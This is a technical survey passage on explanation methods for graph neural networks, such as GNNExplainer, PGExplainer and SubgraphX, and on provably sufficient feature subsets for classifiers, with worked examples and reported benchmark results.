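The parts of a graph often affect a prediction only in combination. Suppose a GNN adds 0.6 to a molecule's score when the molecule contains a complete ring of six bonds. Removing any one bond breaks the ring and lowers the score by 0.6, so testing the bonds one at a time gives them a total importance of 3.6. If we start with an empty molecule and add the bonds one at a time, the first five don't change the score. Shapley values give each bond 0.1, which sums to the correct 0.6, but an explanation limited to five bonds still loses the entire 0.6 because the ring is incomplete.

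Graph explanations also tend to be more useful when they are connected. A chemist can recognize a ring or a nitro group (a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens), but probably not six bonds scattered over a molecule. But if a model responds to nitro groups at opposite ends of a molecule, a connected explanation has to leave one out or include the atoms between them.

### GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer (Ying et al.) learns one mask over edges and another over node attributes. To explain the prediction for node v, it first extracts v's computation graph, which contains only the nodes and edges whose messages can reach v. In Ying et al.'s experiments, computation graphs had fewer than 100 nodes, even when the whole graph was much larger.

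The objective is to find a subgraph S, including the attributes of its nodes, that has the highest mutual information with the prediction Y:

I(S; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term doesn't depend on the selection, so maximizing the mutual information means minimizing the uncertainty of the model's prediction when the model receives only the subgraph.

But entropy can also be low when the model is certain of the wrong class. If one subgraph gives the predicted class a probability of 0.9, the entropy is 0.33. If another gives it 0.02, the entropy is only 0.10, although the model now predicts the other class. To explain a particular class, Ying and colleagues therefore replace entropy with the cross-entropy −log P(y | S), where y is the predicted class. This is 0.11 for the first subgraph and 3.91 for the second. Minimizing it is the same as maximizing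 the class score, so GNNExplainer is close to Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game, with edges in place of pixels.

Ying and colleagues derive the edge mask, whose values scale the messages along the edges, from a random subgraph in which each edge is present or absent independently. They replace the average loss over random subgraphs with the loss of the average subgraph. They say this gives an upper bound on the average loss if the loss is convex, but Jensen's inequality makes it a lower bound. They also acknowledge that the convexity assumption fails for neural networks, so the mask has to be justified by how well it works.

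The attribute mask F selects kinds of attribute, such as "is a nitrogen atom", and applies the same selection to every node in the subgraph. Setting an attribute to zero would miss one that matters but happens to be near zero already. GNNExplainer therefore combines a node's real attributes X with values Z sampled from the data:

masked attributes = Z + (X − Z) ⊙ F

The node keeps its real value where F is 1 and gets the sampled value where F is 0, which is marginal removal applied to node attributes.

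GNNExplainer learns the edge mask with two penalties. One is the sum of the mask values, which favours small subgraphs. The other is the entropy of each mask value m, −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m). It is 0.69 at m = 0.5, 0.33 at m = 0.9, and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes each value towards 0 or 1. After 100 to 300 steps of gradient descent, GNNExplainer discards the edges below the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of at least the requested size.

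For a node's prediction, it then keeps only the connected piece that contains the node. This should lose little, because an edge with no path to the node can't affect its prediction. For a prediction about a whole graph, Ying and colleagues keep the largest connected piece. The same reasoning doesn't apply there, because a GNN usually pools information from every node, so this step can discard another piece that mattered.

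GNNExplainer can also summarize the explanations for a class. It picks a reference node whose internal representation is close to the class average, aligns other nodes' explanations with the reference node's, and takes the median of the aligned edges. Ying and colleagues tried this with ten explanations per class. The summary for molecules that cause mutations contained a nitro group. Aligning graphs is hard in general and is feasible here only because the explanations are small.

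### Tests on planted motifs

To test the method, Ying and colleagues built graphs in which a small pattern, or motif, determines the labels. They attached copies of the motif to random nodes of a larger base graph and then trained a GNN to label the nodes:

| Dataset | Base graph | Planted motifs | Label of a node |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | random graph of 300 nodes | 80 five-node "houses" | top, middle or bottom of a house, or none |
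| BA-Community | two BA-Shapes graphs | houses | role in a house, and which graph |
| Tree-Cycles | binary tree with eight levels | 80 six-node cycles | in a cycle or not |
| Tree-Grid | the same kind of tree | 80 three-by-three grids | in a grid or not |

*GNNExplainer: Generating Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* counted the edges of the motif as the correct explanation and measured how well each method's edge weights separated them from other edges. GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate on average than gradients and the attention weights of a separately trained network. Its largest gain was 43.0%, on Tree-Grid. Attention weights are at a disadvantage because an edge has the same weight whichever node's prediction is being explained.

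For the synthetic graphs, Ying and colleagues set the size of the explanation to the true size of the motif, which a user with a new dataset wouldn't know. This choice probably had little effect on the accuracy figures, which come from the edge weights, but it makes the pictures of recovered house motifs less impressive. The test also assumes that the trained GNN relies on the whole planted motif, which it may not.

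### What the edge mask follows

He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, show that GNNExplainer can often be approximated by a much simpler method that uses only the sign of each edge's gradient. Without penalties, the best mask value for an edge is 1 if increasing the edge's weight raises the output for the predicted class at every weight from 0 to 1, and 0 if it always lowers that output.

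For example, if three edges in a one-layer linear network add 2, 0.1 and −1 to the output, the best mask is 1, 1, 0. The first two edges get the same value although one contributes twenty times as much as the other. The size penalty can separate them, but it also pushes irrelevant edges to 0, the value the harmful edge already has. He, Rafiey and colleagues use their result to explain an earlier observation that GNNExplainer doesn't distinguish evidence against a prediction from irrelevant edges. To find evidence against a prediction, a user can run the method again with the other class as the target.

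The condition on the gradient is strong, but He, Rafiey and colleagues report that it holds surprisingly often in practice. I expect it to fail for redundant parts of a graph. In the invented review model, the gradient for "excellent" is zero when "superb" is fully kept, so its sign can't be used to choose which of the two to keep.

He, Rafiey and colleagues also examine explanations that give an edge a separate weight in each layer. A two-layer GNN can send a message from a node to its neighbour and back along the same edge. If the edge has a single weight w, this message has strength w². The gradient at w = 1 is 2, although removing the edge lowers the strength by only 1. If the edge has one weight per layer, the strength is w₁w₂. When both weights are 1, the gradient for each is 1, which matches the effect of removing the edge from that layer. They prove that layerwise gradients and layerwise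 removal always agree in linear GNNs.

In their review of earlier comparisons, plain gradients were a consistently strong baseline and often beat more sophisticated methods. This is hard to reconcile with the large gains in the original GNNExplainer tests, so those gains may not carry over to other datasets and architectures.

### One selector for every graph

GNNExplainer has to optimize a new mask for each prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, instead train one selector for all of them. Their method, PGExplainer, works as follows:

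1. Run the trained GNN on the complete graph and take the list of numbers it computes for each node.
2. For each edge, give a small network the lists of the two nodes it connects. The network returns a number ω, which is higher for edges it considers important. To explain one node's prediction, the network also receives that node's list, because an edge can matter for one node and not for another.
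3. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and give the edge the mask value m = σ((ω + log(u/(1 − u)))/τ), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and τ is a temperature, as in L2X.
4. Run the frozen GNN on the masked graph, and adjust the small network so that the output moves closer to the original prediction.

If ω is 1 and u is 0.3, the mask value m is 0.54 at a temperature of 1 and 0.82 at a temperature of 0.1. If ω is 1 and u is drawn at random, the probability that m exceeds 0.5 is 0.73 at either temperature. After training, PGExplainer drops the noise and ranks the edges by ω.

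The method samples each edge independently, which suits the ring of six bonds badly. If every bond had a probability of 0.5, and the choices were strictly yes or no, only one sample in 64 would contain the whole ring. Luo and colleagues suggest an optional penalty that favours connected selections. For two edges that share a node, with mask values m₁ and m₂, it is

−[(1 − m₁) log(1 − m₂) + m₁ log m₂]

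The penalty is 0.33 when both values are 0.9, but 2.08 when the first is 0.9 and the second is 0.1. The paper's main experiments did not use it, to keep the comparison with GNNExplainer fair.

Because the GNN is frozen, the selector can't train it to infer the label from which edges were selected, as can happen in L2X and INVASE. But the selector can still learn to pick edges that produce a confident prediction on a cut-down graph unlike those the GNN was trained on. Sharing one selector also gives symmetrical edges identical scores. If a molecule has two nitro groups in symmetrical positions, their corresponding atoms have identical embeddings, so the bonds in both groups get the same scores, even when one group would be enough for the prediction.

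Luo and colleagues tested PGExplainer on GNNExplainer's four datasets and added BA-2Motifs, in which a whole graph's label depends on whether it contains a house-shaped motif or a five-node cycle. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the motif. PGExplainer's AUC was up to 13.0% higher than the best alternative's for node labels and up to 24.7% higher for graph labels. PGExplainer was also up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer, because it produces a new explanation in one pass over the edges, while GNNExplainer needs a pass for each optimization step.

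### Searching for a connected subgraph

Both methods score edges and leave the user to assemble a subgraph. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which searches over connected subgraphs directly using Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go.

The root of the search tree is the whole graph. Each branch removes one node along with its edges. If this splits the graph, SubgraphX keeps only the largest piece, so every subgraph in the tree is connected. A run down the tree ends when the subgraph is small enough, and after 20 runs SubgraphX returns the best small subgraph it has found.

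At each step, the search chooses the removal with the highest value of

Q + λR√N/(1 + C)

R is the importance score of the subgraph left after the removal, and Q is the average score at the end of earlier runs that chose this removal. C counts those runs, N counts all runs through this point in the tree, and λ sets how much the search explores. Suppose λ is 5 and all three runs so far chose the first of two removals, with Q and R both 0.4. The first removal's value is 0.4 + 0.87, or 1.27. The second removal has never been chosen and leaves a subgraph with a score of 0.3, so its value is 2.60 and the next run chooses it. As the counts grow, the second term shrinks and the search returns to the removals that led to high-scoring subgraphs.

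The importance score is a Shapley value that treats the whole subgraph as one player and each node outside it as another. SubgraphX estimates this value by averaging how much the subgraph adds to the class score over random selections of the outside nodes. In a GNN with L layers, a subgraph mostly interacts with nodes up to L edges away, so the calculation includes only these. SubgraphX removes a node by setting its attributes to zero. This removes less information than deleting the node, but Yuan and colleagues prefer it because GNNs can be very sensitive to structural changes.

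Yuan and colleagues prefer Shapley values to the GNN's score for the subgraph alone because, they say, that score can't capture the subgraph's interactions with the rest of the graph. The two measures can also rank subgraphs differently. Suppose the three words of the invented review are nodes, all connected to one another, and a GNN gives the same scores as before. If the explanation may keep two nodes, "excellent" and "cheap" have the highest score alone, 0.9. Treated as a single player, this pair adds 0.8 to an empty review but only 0.2 to one that contains "superb", so its Shapley value is 0.5. "Excellent" and "superb" add 0.6 in both cases, so their Shapley value is 0.6 and SubgraphX selects them. A subgraph's Shapley value depends partly on how sufficient it is and partly on how necessary it is. A user who wants only a sufficient subgraph would do better with the GNN's score for the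 subgraph alone.

The search takes a lot of computation. Yuan and colleagues used 100 random selections per subgraph, each of which takes two runs of the GNN, and considered up to 12 removals at every step. One step down the tree can therefore take 2,400 runs. To limit the number of removals, they considered removing only the nodes with the fewest edges or only those with the most. On 50 molecules, removing the nodes with the fewest edges took 107 seconds per molecule. Removing those with the most took 22 seconds but gave somewhat worse explanations.

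### How the three methods compare

Yuan and colleagues timed all three methods on 50 molecules, averaging 25 atoms each, from a dataset about crossing the blood-brain barrier. They also measured Fidelity, which here means the drop in the class score after removing the explanation from the graph.

| | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | SubgraphX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | a weight for each edge and each kind of attribute | a score for each edge | one set of nodes |
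| Always connected | no | no | yes |
| Needs from the GNN | gradients | gradients and internal node representations | output only |
| Seconds per graph | 16.2 | 0.02, after 362 of training | 77.8 |
| Fidelity | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.55 |

At these speeds, PGExplainer takes less total time than GNNExplainer, including training, when there are at least 23 graphs to explain. SubgraphX is by far the slowest, but removing the subgraphs it selected lowered the score about three times as much. Limiting the Shapley calculation to nearby nodes made it 11 times faster with no loss of Fidelity. Calculating the Shapley values exactly took more than ten hours.

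SubgraphX also had the highest Fidelity in five of six experiments on different datasets and networks. PGExplainer did slightly better in the sixth, on BA-Shapes. Part of SubgraphX's lead comes from the choice of measure, since its score is higher for subgraphs whose removal lowers the prediction, while the other two methods test only what happens when everything else is removed.

The pictures in these papers are weaker evidence. All three groups explained a model trained on MUTAG, a collection of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. Ying and colleagues count it as a success that GNNExplainer highlights carbon rings along with nitro and amino groups. Luo and colleagues observe that carbon rings are common in both classes, so they count the ring in GNNExplainer's explanation as a mistake and praise PGExplainer for finding only the nitro groups. Yuan and colleagues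 praise SubgraphX for finding the carbon rings. The models and data differed (4,337 molecules in the first two papers and 188 in the third), so all three explanations could be faithful. But each group judged them by what chemistry suggests the model should use, and the model may have used other features.

### Grouping edges before testing them

In *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) object to methods that test edges one at a time. Their example is the nitro group, whose effect can be much larger than the sum of its bonds' effects. Their method, SeeExplainer, therefore divides the graph into groups of nodes before testing.

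In a graph with n nodes, the method takes the √n nodes with the most edges as centres and forms groups by assigning every other node to a centre. It then splits a group in two whenever the ratios of edges to nodes in the two parts add up to more than the ratio in the whole group. Finally, it tests how much removing each group, and each edge between groups, lowers the output, and keeps those whose removal lowers it by more than removing a single edge does on average.

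This method needs far fewer tests than a search over subgraphs, but the grouping depends only on the shape of the graph, not on the GNN. A nitro group on its own has two bonds and three atoms, a ratio of 0.67. Splitting off one oxygen gives 0.5 + 0, which is less than 0.67, so the group stays whole. A ring of six atoms has a ratio of 1. Cutting it into two chains of three gives 0.67 + 0.67, which is more than 1, so the method splits the ring even though this kind of structure only works when complete.

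### Joining necessity and sufficiency

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer search for sufficient subgraphs, and other graph methods search for necessary ones. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, illustrate the shortcomings of both with a chat group that a GNN classifies as sports lovers. A few of the football fans might be necessary for the prediction but not enough to produce it. Nearly the whole group might be sufficient, but that would include people who only like snacks. Cai, Zhu and colleagues want an explanation that contains all the sports lovers and nobody else.

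Their objective is the probability of necessity and sufficiency, a concept from the theory of causation. It is the probability that the model makes its prediction ŷ when the explanation ξ is present and would not make it otherwise:

PNS(ξ) = P(Y ≠ ŷ without ξ, and Y = ŷ with ξ)

This joint probability generally can't be computed from the two separate probabilities, because they don't determine how often both conditions hold together. Cai and colleagues therefore maximize a lower bound:

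max{0, P(Y ≠ ŷ without ξ) + P(Y = ŷ with ξ) − 1}

The bound is exact if adding the explanation never changes the prediction ŷ. The NSEG method estimates the two probabilities with masks on edges and nodes. It samples many alternatives to the explanation, whereas an earlier method, CF², tests only one.

If the only alternative is to delete the explanation ξ, the bound simplifies to the score with only ξ kept minus the score with ξ removed. For the invented review, this difference is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 for "excellent" and "cheap", and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for "excellent" and "superb". Selecting all three words gives 0.8, more than either pair, so the objective still needs a limit on the explanation's size.

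Cai and colleagues criticize CF² for balancing necessity and sufficiency with weights that someone has to choose, but their own bound weights the two equally. In this simple case, it therefore ranks subsets in the same order as the weighted sum from *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* with α set to one half. Equal weighting has a basis in probability theory, though a user who cares mainly about sufficiency might still want different weights.

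### Letting the user set the weights

Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026), in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, leave the weights to the user. Under a limit on the number of edges, their method looks for the connected subgraph with the highest weighted sum of three scores:

- **Fidelity** combines the change in the class score when one removes the subgraph with how well the subgraph preserves the score alone. It uses the harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low.
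- **Interpretability** measures how well the subgraph matches a library of familiar motifs that the user supplies. A motif counts for more if it is more common in the predicted class than in the other class, and counts against the subgraph if it is less common.
- **Stability** measures how similar the subgraph is to the explanations of slightly altered copies of the graph.

For "excellent" and "superb", the two parts of the fidelity score are 0.6 and 0.8, and their harmonic mean is 0.69. For "excellent" and "cheap", they are 0.2 and 1, and their harmonic mean is 0.33. The two synonyms therefore score higher on this measure too.

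Stability is hard to optimize because it depends on other explanations, whose stability depends on still others. The method therefore first explains the graph and its altered copies using only fidelity and interpretability, then searches again for a subgraph that also resembles those first explanations. Like SubgraphX, both stages use tree search, but they build a subgraph one node at a time instead of cutting the graph down.

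Verma and colleagues compared their method with SubgraphX, limiting explanations to 6, 8, 10 or 12 edges. Their method had higher fidelity at every limit on MUTAG, but only at 10 and 12 edges on BA-2Motifs. SubgraphX did better on another synthetic dataset, and the results on a dataset of proteins were too noisy to show which was better. Their method had a clearer advantage in speed. It was more than ten times as fast as SubgraphX at every limit on BA-2Motifs. On MUTAG, it was 1.9 times as fast at 12 edges and 3.9 times as fast at 6, because building up an explanation takes less time when the explanation is smaller, while cutting a graph down takes more.

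They then varied the weights to see which goals conflict. On MUTAG, with a library of 20 chemical motifs, putting more weight on fidelity made the explanations less interpretable. On BA-2Motifs, fidelity and interpretability rose and fell together because the library contained exactly the two shapes that determine the labels. The weight on stability made almost no difference on MUTAG, which isn't surprising, since the stability score multiplies similarity by the quality of the first-stage explanations and so partly repeats the other two scores.

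A high interpretability weight can produce explanations that confirm what the user already believes, because a subgraph that matches a familiar motif looks convincing whether or not the model uses it. Setting the weight to zero on MUTAG had no detectable effect on fidelity, so zero is a sensible default for anyone who mainly wants to know what the model does. Verma and colleagues also point out that a weighted sum can't reach every compromise between objectives. For the same reason, a penalty on size can miss the best single word, which a fixed budget would find.

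### GNNs that explain themselves

Some GNNs select a subgraph as part of making the prediction. *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) describes an early design called the graph information bottleneck. One component picks a compressed subgraph, and a GNN then predicts the label from that subgraph alone. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes the information that the subgraph retains about the original graph.

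*Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) limits information by adding randomness. Its model, GSAT, gives each edge its own probability of being kept and adds a penalty when this probability differs from a fixed value. If the fixed value is 0.5, the penalty is 0.37 for a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, and zero for 0.5. The probability of an edge that doesn't help the prediction therefore moves to 0.5, where the noise is greatest. Only useful edges improve the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty for a more reliable signal.

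GSAT does not assume that explanations are small or connected, which Miao and colleagues consider an advantage because such assumptions can bias the result. But an irrelevant edge can keep an intermediate score instead of falling to zero, so the user has to decide which edges belong to the explanation.

These models predict from the subgraph they select, but that may not make their explanations faithful. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested several of them with different measures of faithfulness in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* and found limitations in both the models and the measures.

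When such a model receives its own explanation as input, it may return a different one, dropping some edges and adding others. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) study this in four models, including GSAT, in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*. They run each model to get a mask, multiply the graph's edges by the mask, and run the model again on the result to get a second mask.

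The direct cause is message passing. The model scores an edge using the lists of numbers at its two end nodes, and those numbers depend on messages from the surrounding graph. Masking the graph weakens some of these messages, which changes the numbers and therefore the scores.

In BA-2Motifs, however, the edges of the planted motif mostly kept their scores, and the changes were concentrated in a subset of the other edges. Tai and colleagues suggest that the model learns a positive or negative signal for some edges and none for the rest, and that the scores of the rest change with those of neighbouring edges. To test this, they compared the change in each edge's score with the changes in its neighbours' scores. Under a weak size penalty, these changes were more closely related for unimportant edges than for motif edges. As the penalty grew, the motif edges' scores also began to change with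 their neighbours' scores, and at the strongest setting the model's accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%. These results support the hypothesis only indirectly, because nobody observed the signals themselves.

Tai and colleagues turn the inconsistency into a correction that they call Self-Denoising. It lowers an edge's score m₁ according to how much the second score m₂ differs from it:

corrected score = max(0, (1 − η|m₁ − m₂|) × m₁)

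Suppose one edge scores 0.9 and then 0.4, and another scores 0.8 and then 0.78. With η = 1, the corrected scores are 0.45 and 0.78, so the second edge, which is more stable, now ranks first. The correction needs no retraining and adds 4% to 6% to the computation. Comparing the explanations of five separately trained models can also reveal unreliable edges, but it adds about 400%. Combining the two methods worked better than comparing the five models alone.

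Across four models and four datasets, Self-Denoising improved agreement with the known or human-marked explanations in all 16 cases, by up to 3.9 percentage points. Results were mixed for faithfulness, measured as the change in the prediction when the model receives only the explanation. For one model on a set of molecules, this change rose from 0.37% to 1.22%, where lower is better. Tai and colleagues attribute such cases partly to distribution shift, since the corrected masks differ from those used to train the classifier. Retraining just the classifier for ten epochs raised accuracy by up to 8 points, though some of that gain may come from the extra training itself.

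A changed explanation doesn't prove that the first one was wrong. The model used the first mask to make its original prediction, and the second mask explains its response to a different graph. The inconsistency is still a warning that an edge may have a high score only because of its surroundings. In that case the prediction may not depend on the edge, and a chemist who reads the score as evidence about that bond could be misled.

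## Subsets with proven sufficiency

Most methods described so far test a subset with only one removal rule. Strict sufficiency requires the prediction to stay the same whatever values the other features take, so researchers prove it from the model's weights or rules rather than by testing examples.

### Abductive explanations

If f(x) is the class the model predicts for input x, a subset S is strictly sufficient when f(z) = f(x) for every input z that has the same values as x on S. An abductive explanation is a strictly sufficient subset that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) also calls it a "PI-explanation" (short for prime implicant, the equivalent notion in logic) or a "sufficient reason". But in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues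 (2020) call any strictly sufficient subset a sufficient reason, even if it contains unnecessary features.

Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant has both a job and savings, or has no debts. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, use the same logical rule, without the loans, to show how a small neural network can compute such a function. Two applicants both have a job and savings, but only one has debts. The model approves both. The table shows how often it would still approve them if we fixed some features and tried every combination of the others:

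| Features fixed | Applicant without debts | Applicant with debts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| job | 75% | 75% |
| savings | 75% | 75% |
| debts | 100% | 25% |
| job, savings | 100% | 100% |
| job, debts | 100% | 50% |
| savings, debts | 100% | 50% |
| all three | 100% | 100% |

A subset is strictly sufficient if its entry is 100%. The applicant without debts has two abductive explanations, {debts} and {job, savings}. Removing any feature from either one would make it insufficient, so both are minimal, and {debts} is the smallest. The subset {job, debts} is sufficient but not minimal, because {debts} is sufficient on its own.

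### Freeing one feature at a time

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, find a minimal subset with a deletion algorithm:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the input.
2. Free one feature, and ask a solver whether any values of the free features would change the prediction.
3. If none would, leave the feature free. Otherwise fix it again. Repeat step 2 for the next feature.

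For the applicant without debts, if we try the job first, then savings, then debts, we can free the job and the savings, and the algorithm returns {debts}. If we try debts first, we can free it but neither of the others, and the algorithm returns {job, savings}. The algorithm always returns a minimal subset, but the order of the features determines which one.

One pass is enough because fixing an extra feature only removes inputs that need checking, so it can't make a strictly sufficient subset insufficient. If the algorithm can't free a feature while many others are fixed, it can't free it later, when fewer are fixed. The backward search in SIS has no such guarantee, which is why it missed that "good" alone was enough in the review "not bad, good". The strict definition requires all three words. It rejects "good" alone because the score falls to 0.4 if "not" is also present.

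The solver takes the network as a set of constraints. Many networks use neurons that output max(v, 0), where v is a weighted sum of their inputs. Ignatiev and colleagues write v = y − s, where y and s can't be negative, and add a yes-or-no variable that forces one of them to be zero. This makes y the neuron's output. If v is −3, for example, y is 0 and s is 3. The solver then looks for values of the free features that satisfy all the constraints and change the predicted class. If it proves there are none, the fixed features are strictly sufficient.

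Ignatiev and colleagues use the counterexamples to find the smallest subset. For the applicant without debts, we start by fixing nothing. The model rejects someone with debts and no job or savings, so the explanation must include at least one of the three features. We try {job}, and the model rejects someone with a job, debts and no savings, so the explanation must include savings or debts. We try {savings}, and a similar counterexample shows that the explanation must include job or debts. The smallest subset that meets all three requirements is {debts}, and the solver confirms that it is sufficient. In the worst case, this procedure needs exponentially many calls to the solver.

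Ignatiev and colleagues tested both procedures on tables with 9 to 32 columns, using networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Minimal subsets kept 60.5% of the columns on average and usually took less than a second to find. On a hepatitis dataset with 19 columns, minimal subsets averaged 11.4 columns and took 0.06 seconds to find, while the smallest subsets averaged 9.4 columns and took 2.9 seconds. On three of the 12 datasets, the search for the smallest subsets did not finish within the half-hour limit.

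They also trained similar networks to tell two handwritten digits apart. A minimal subset took about 53 seconds to find and kept 64% of the 784 pixels on average. The search for the smallest subset did not finish for any image within an hour. When the algorithm tried to free pixels from top left to bottom right, it kept mostly the bottom of the image. This reflected the search order and did not help explain why the network had recognized the digit.

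### What the complexity results mean

Barceló and colleagues compare how hard these problems are for different models with yes-or-no inputs:

| Task | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a subset is strictly sufficient | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest such subset | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

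A subset is sufficient for a decision tree's prediction if every branch that agrees with the fixed features ends in the same class. This is quick to check, so the deletion algorithm is fast for trees, but no known method efficiently finds the smallest sufficient subset for every tree. For a linear classifier, the top-k rule finds the smallest sufficient subset if it ranks features by how strongly they support the decision.

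For a neural network, one counterexample is enough to show that a subset is not sufficient, but there may be no short proof that a subset is sufficient. Finding the smallest sufficient subset is harder still, and would remain as hard as an NP-complete problem even if a solver could check any subset instantly. Users of neural networks therefore usually look for a minimal subset instead, meaning one that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. This takes one solver call per feature, although each call can be slow.

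*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) extends the hardness results to continuous inputs. It also proves that finding the smallest subset is NP-complete even with a single fixed replacement for the removed features, as in SIS. These are worst-case results, and Barceló and colleagues say a finer analysis is needed to describe how hard particular models are to explain in practice.

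### Allowing a few exceptions

A subset that preserves the prediction for 99% of the possible values may be useful even though it isn't strictly sufficient. Wäldchen and colleagues call S a δ-relevant set if

P(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S) ≥ δ

where the free features take random values, each independent and uniform. In the loan example, {job} is enough for δ = 0.75. For yes-or-no inputs, this is the same as the rate-distortion criterion of Macdonald and colleagues, with a distortion of at most (1 − δ)/2.

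The exact problem remains hard even when exceptions are allowed. For 1/2 ≤ δ < 1, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of a given size exists is NP^PP-complete. The NP part comes from the number of candidate subsets, and the PP part from checking a single subset. That check can require counting the combinations that preserve the prediction, because a probability just below δ is hard to tell from one equal to δ.

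In practice, one can accept a small margin of error and estimate the probability by sampling. By a standard bound, about 2,400 random inputs are enough to tell a probability of 0.95 from one of 0.90 with at most a 5% risk of error. This only makes it easier to check a given set, since Wäldchen and colleagues prove that even with such a margin, the smallest set remains as hard to approximate as the smallest rate-distortion explanation.

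The deletion algorithm also loses its guarantee, because fixing another feature can lower the probability. For the applicant with debts and δ = 0.7, we can try to free the job, then savings, then debts. Freeing the job would leave {savings, debts} at 50%, so we keep the job fixed. We keep savings fixed for the same reason, but we can free debts. The result is {job, savings}, although either feature alone reaches 75%.

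*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) searches for approximately sufficient subsets by sampling. An anchor is a rule such as "has a job", and its precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the original input. The method looks for a rule whose precision is above a chosen threshold. It needs only the model's outputs, and its guarantee that the rule meets the threshold holds with high probability, not with certainty. In the loan example, "has a job" has a precision of 75% under uniform sampling, so it would pass a threshold of 70% but not 90%.

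A rule also tells the user which other inputs it applies to. In a user study, Ribeiro and colleagues found that people given anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely, and with less effort, than those given linear explanations. The Alan Turing Institute notes that the method needs extensive sampling, has to divide continuous features into ranges, and may find no rule if the threshold is too strict.

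### Proofs for larger networks

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, speed up the deletion algorithm by running most of the checks on a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave similarly and track the error this could introduce, so the smaller network returns a range for each class that is certain to contain the original network's output. If the predicted class's range lies entirely above the range of every other class, the fixed features are sufficient for the original network too.

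In the paper's simplified example, fixing one feature gives the predicted class a range of 17–59 and the other class a range of 4–28. These ranges overlap, so the check is inconclusive. Splitting some of the merged neurons narrows the ranges to 37–55 and 8–22, which proves that the feature is sufficient. In the experiments, the algorithm starts with 10% of the neurons and adds another 10% whenever it can neither prove sufficiency nor find a counterexample that also changes the original network's prediction.

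They tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs (GTSRB). The digit network had seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, and the others had two convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. The proofs cover only small changes to the free pixels, up to the limit in the first row:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to a free pixel | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
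| Pixels in the image | 784 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Pixels kept at the time limit, ordinary deletion | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Pixels kept at the time limit, merged neurons | 204 | 308 | 231 |
| Seconds per explanation, ordinary deletion | 208 | 1,838 | 23,504 |
| Seconds per explanation, merged neurons | 122 | 1,181 | 10,235 |
| Anchors subsets that were sufficient | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| SIS subsets that were sufficient | 22% | 0% | 6% |

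The time limits were 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds. Merging neurons cut the running time by 36% to 56%, but explaining one traffic sign still took almost three hours. These networks are far smaller than the ResNet-50 and the language models in earlier sections.

Many verifiers save time by computing only an outer bound on the network's output, so they can fail to confirm that a sufficient subset is sufficient. When this happens, the algorithm keeps a feature it could have freed. The final subset is still provably sufficient, but it may not be minimal.

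### Training a network to report a sufficient subset

Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search by training the network to output a subset along with its prediction. Their method, sufficient subset training (SST), gives the network a second output with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature. It keeps the features with values of at least 0.5, replaces the others, and runs the network again. Training minimizes

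prediction loss + λ × faithfulness loss + ξ × size loss

The faithfulness loss is low if the second run gives the same class as the first, and the size loss is the sum of the feature values. The replacements can be a fixed baseline, random values, or the output of an adversarial attack, which searches for small changes to the free features that would alter the prediction.

With adversarial attacks that changed each free pixel by at most 0.12, Bassan, Eliav and Gur obtained these results:

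| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels kept by SST | 1.4% | 13.0% | 0.5% |
| Predictions that survived the attack, SST | 99.3% | 90.4% | 80.9% |
| Predictions that survived the attack, SIS | 98.1% | 84.6% | 77.3% |
| Change in accuracy from SST, in points | +0.15 | −1.96 | −4.7 |

SST also worked with BERT. On movie reviews, it kept 29% of the text when mask tokens replaced the other words, and the prediction stayed the same for 98% of reviews. When random words replaced them instead, it kept 50% of the text. Accuracy fell by less than one point in both cases.

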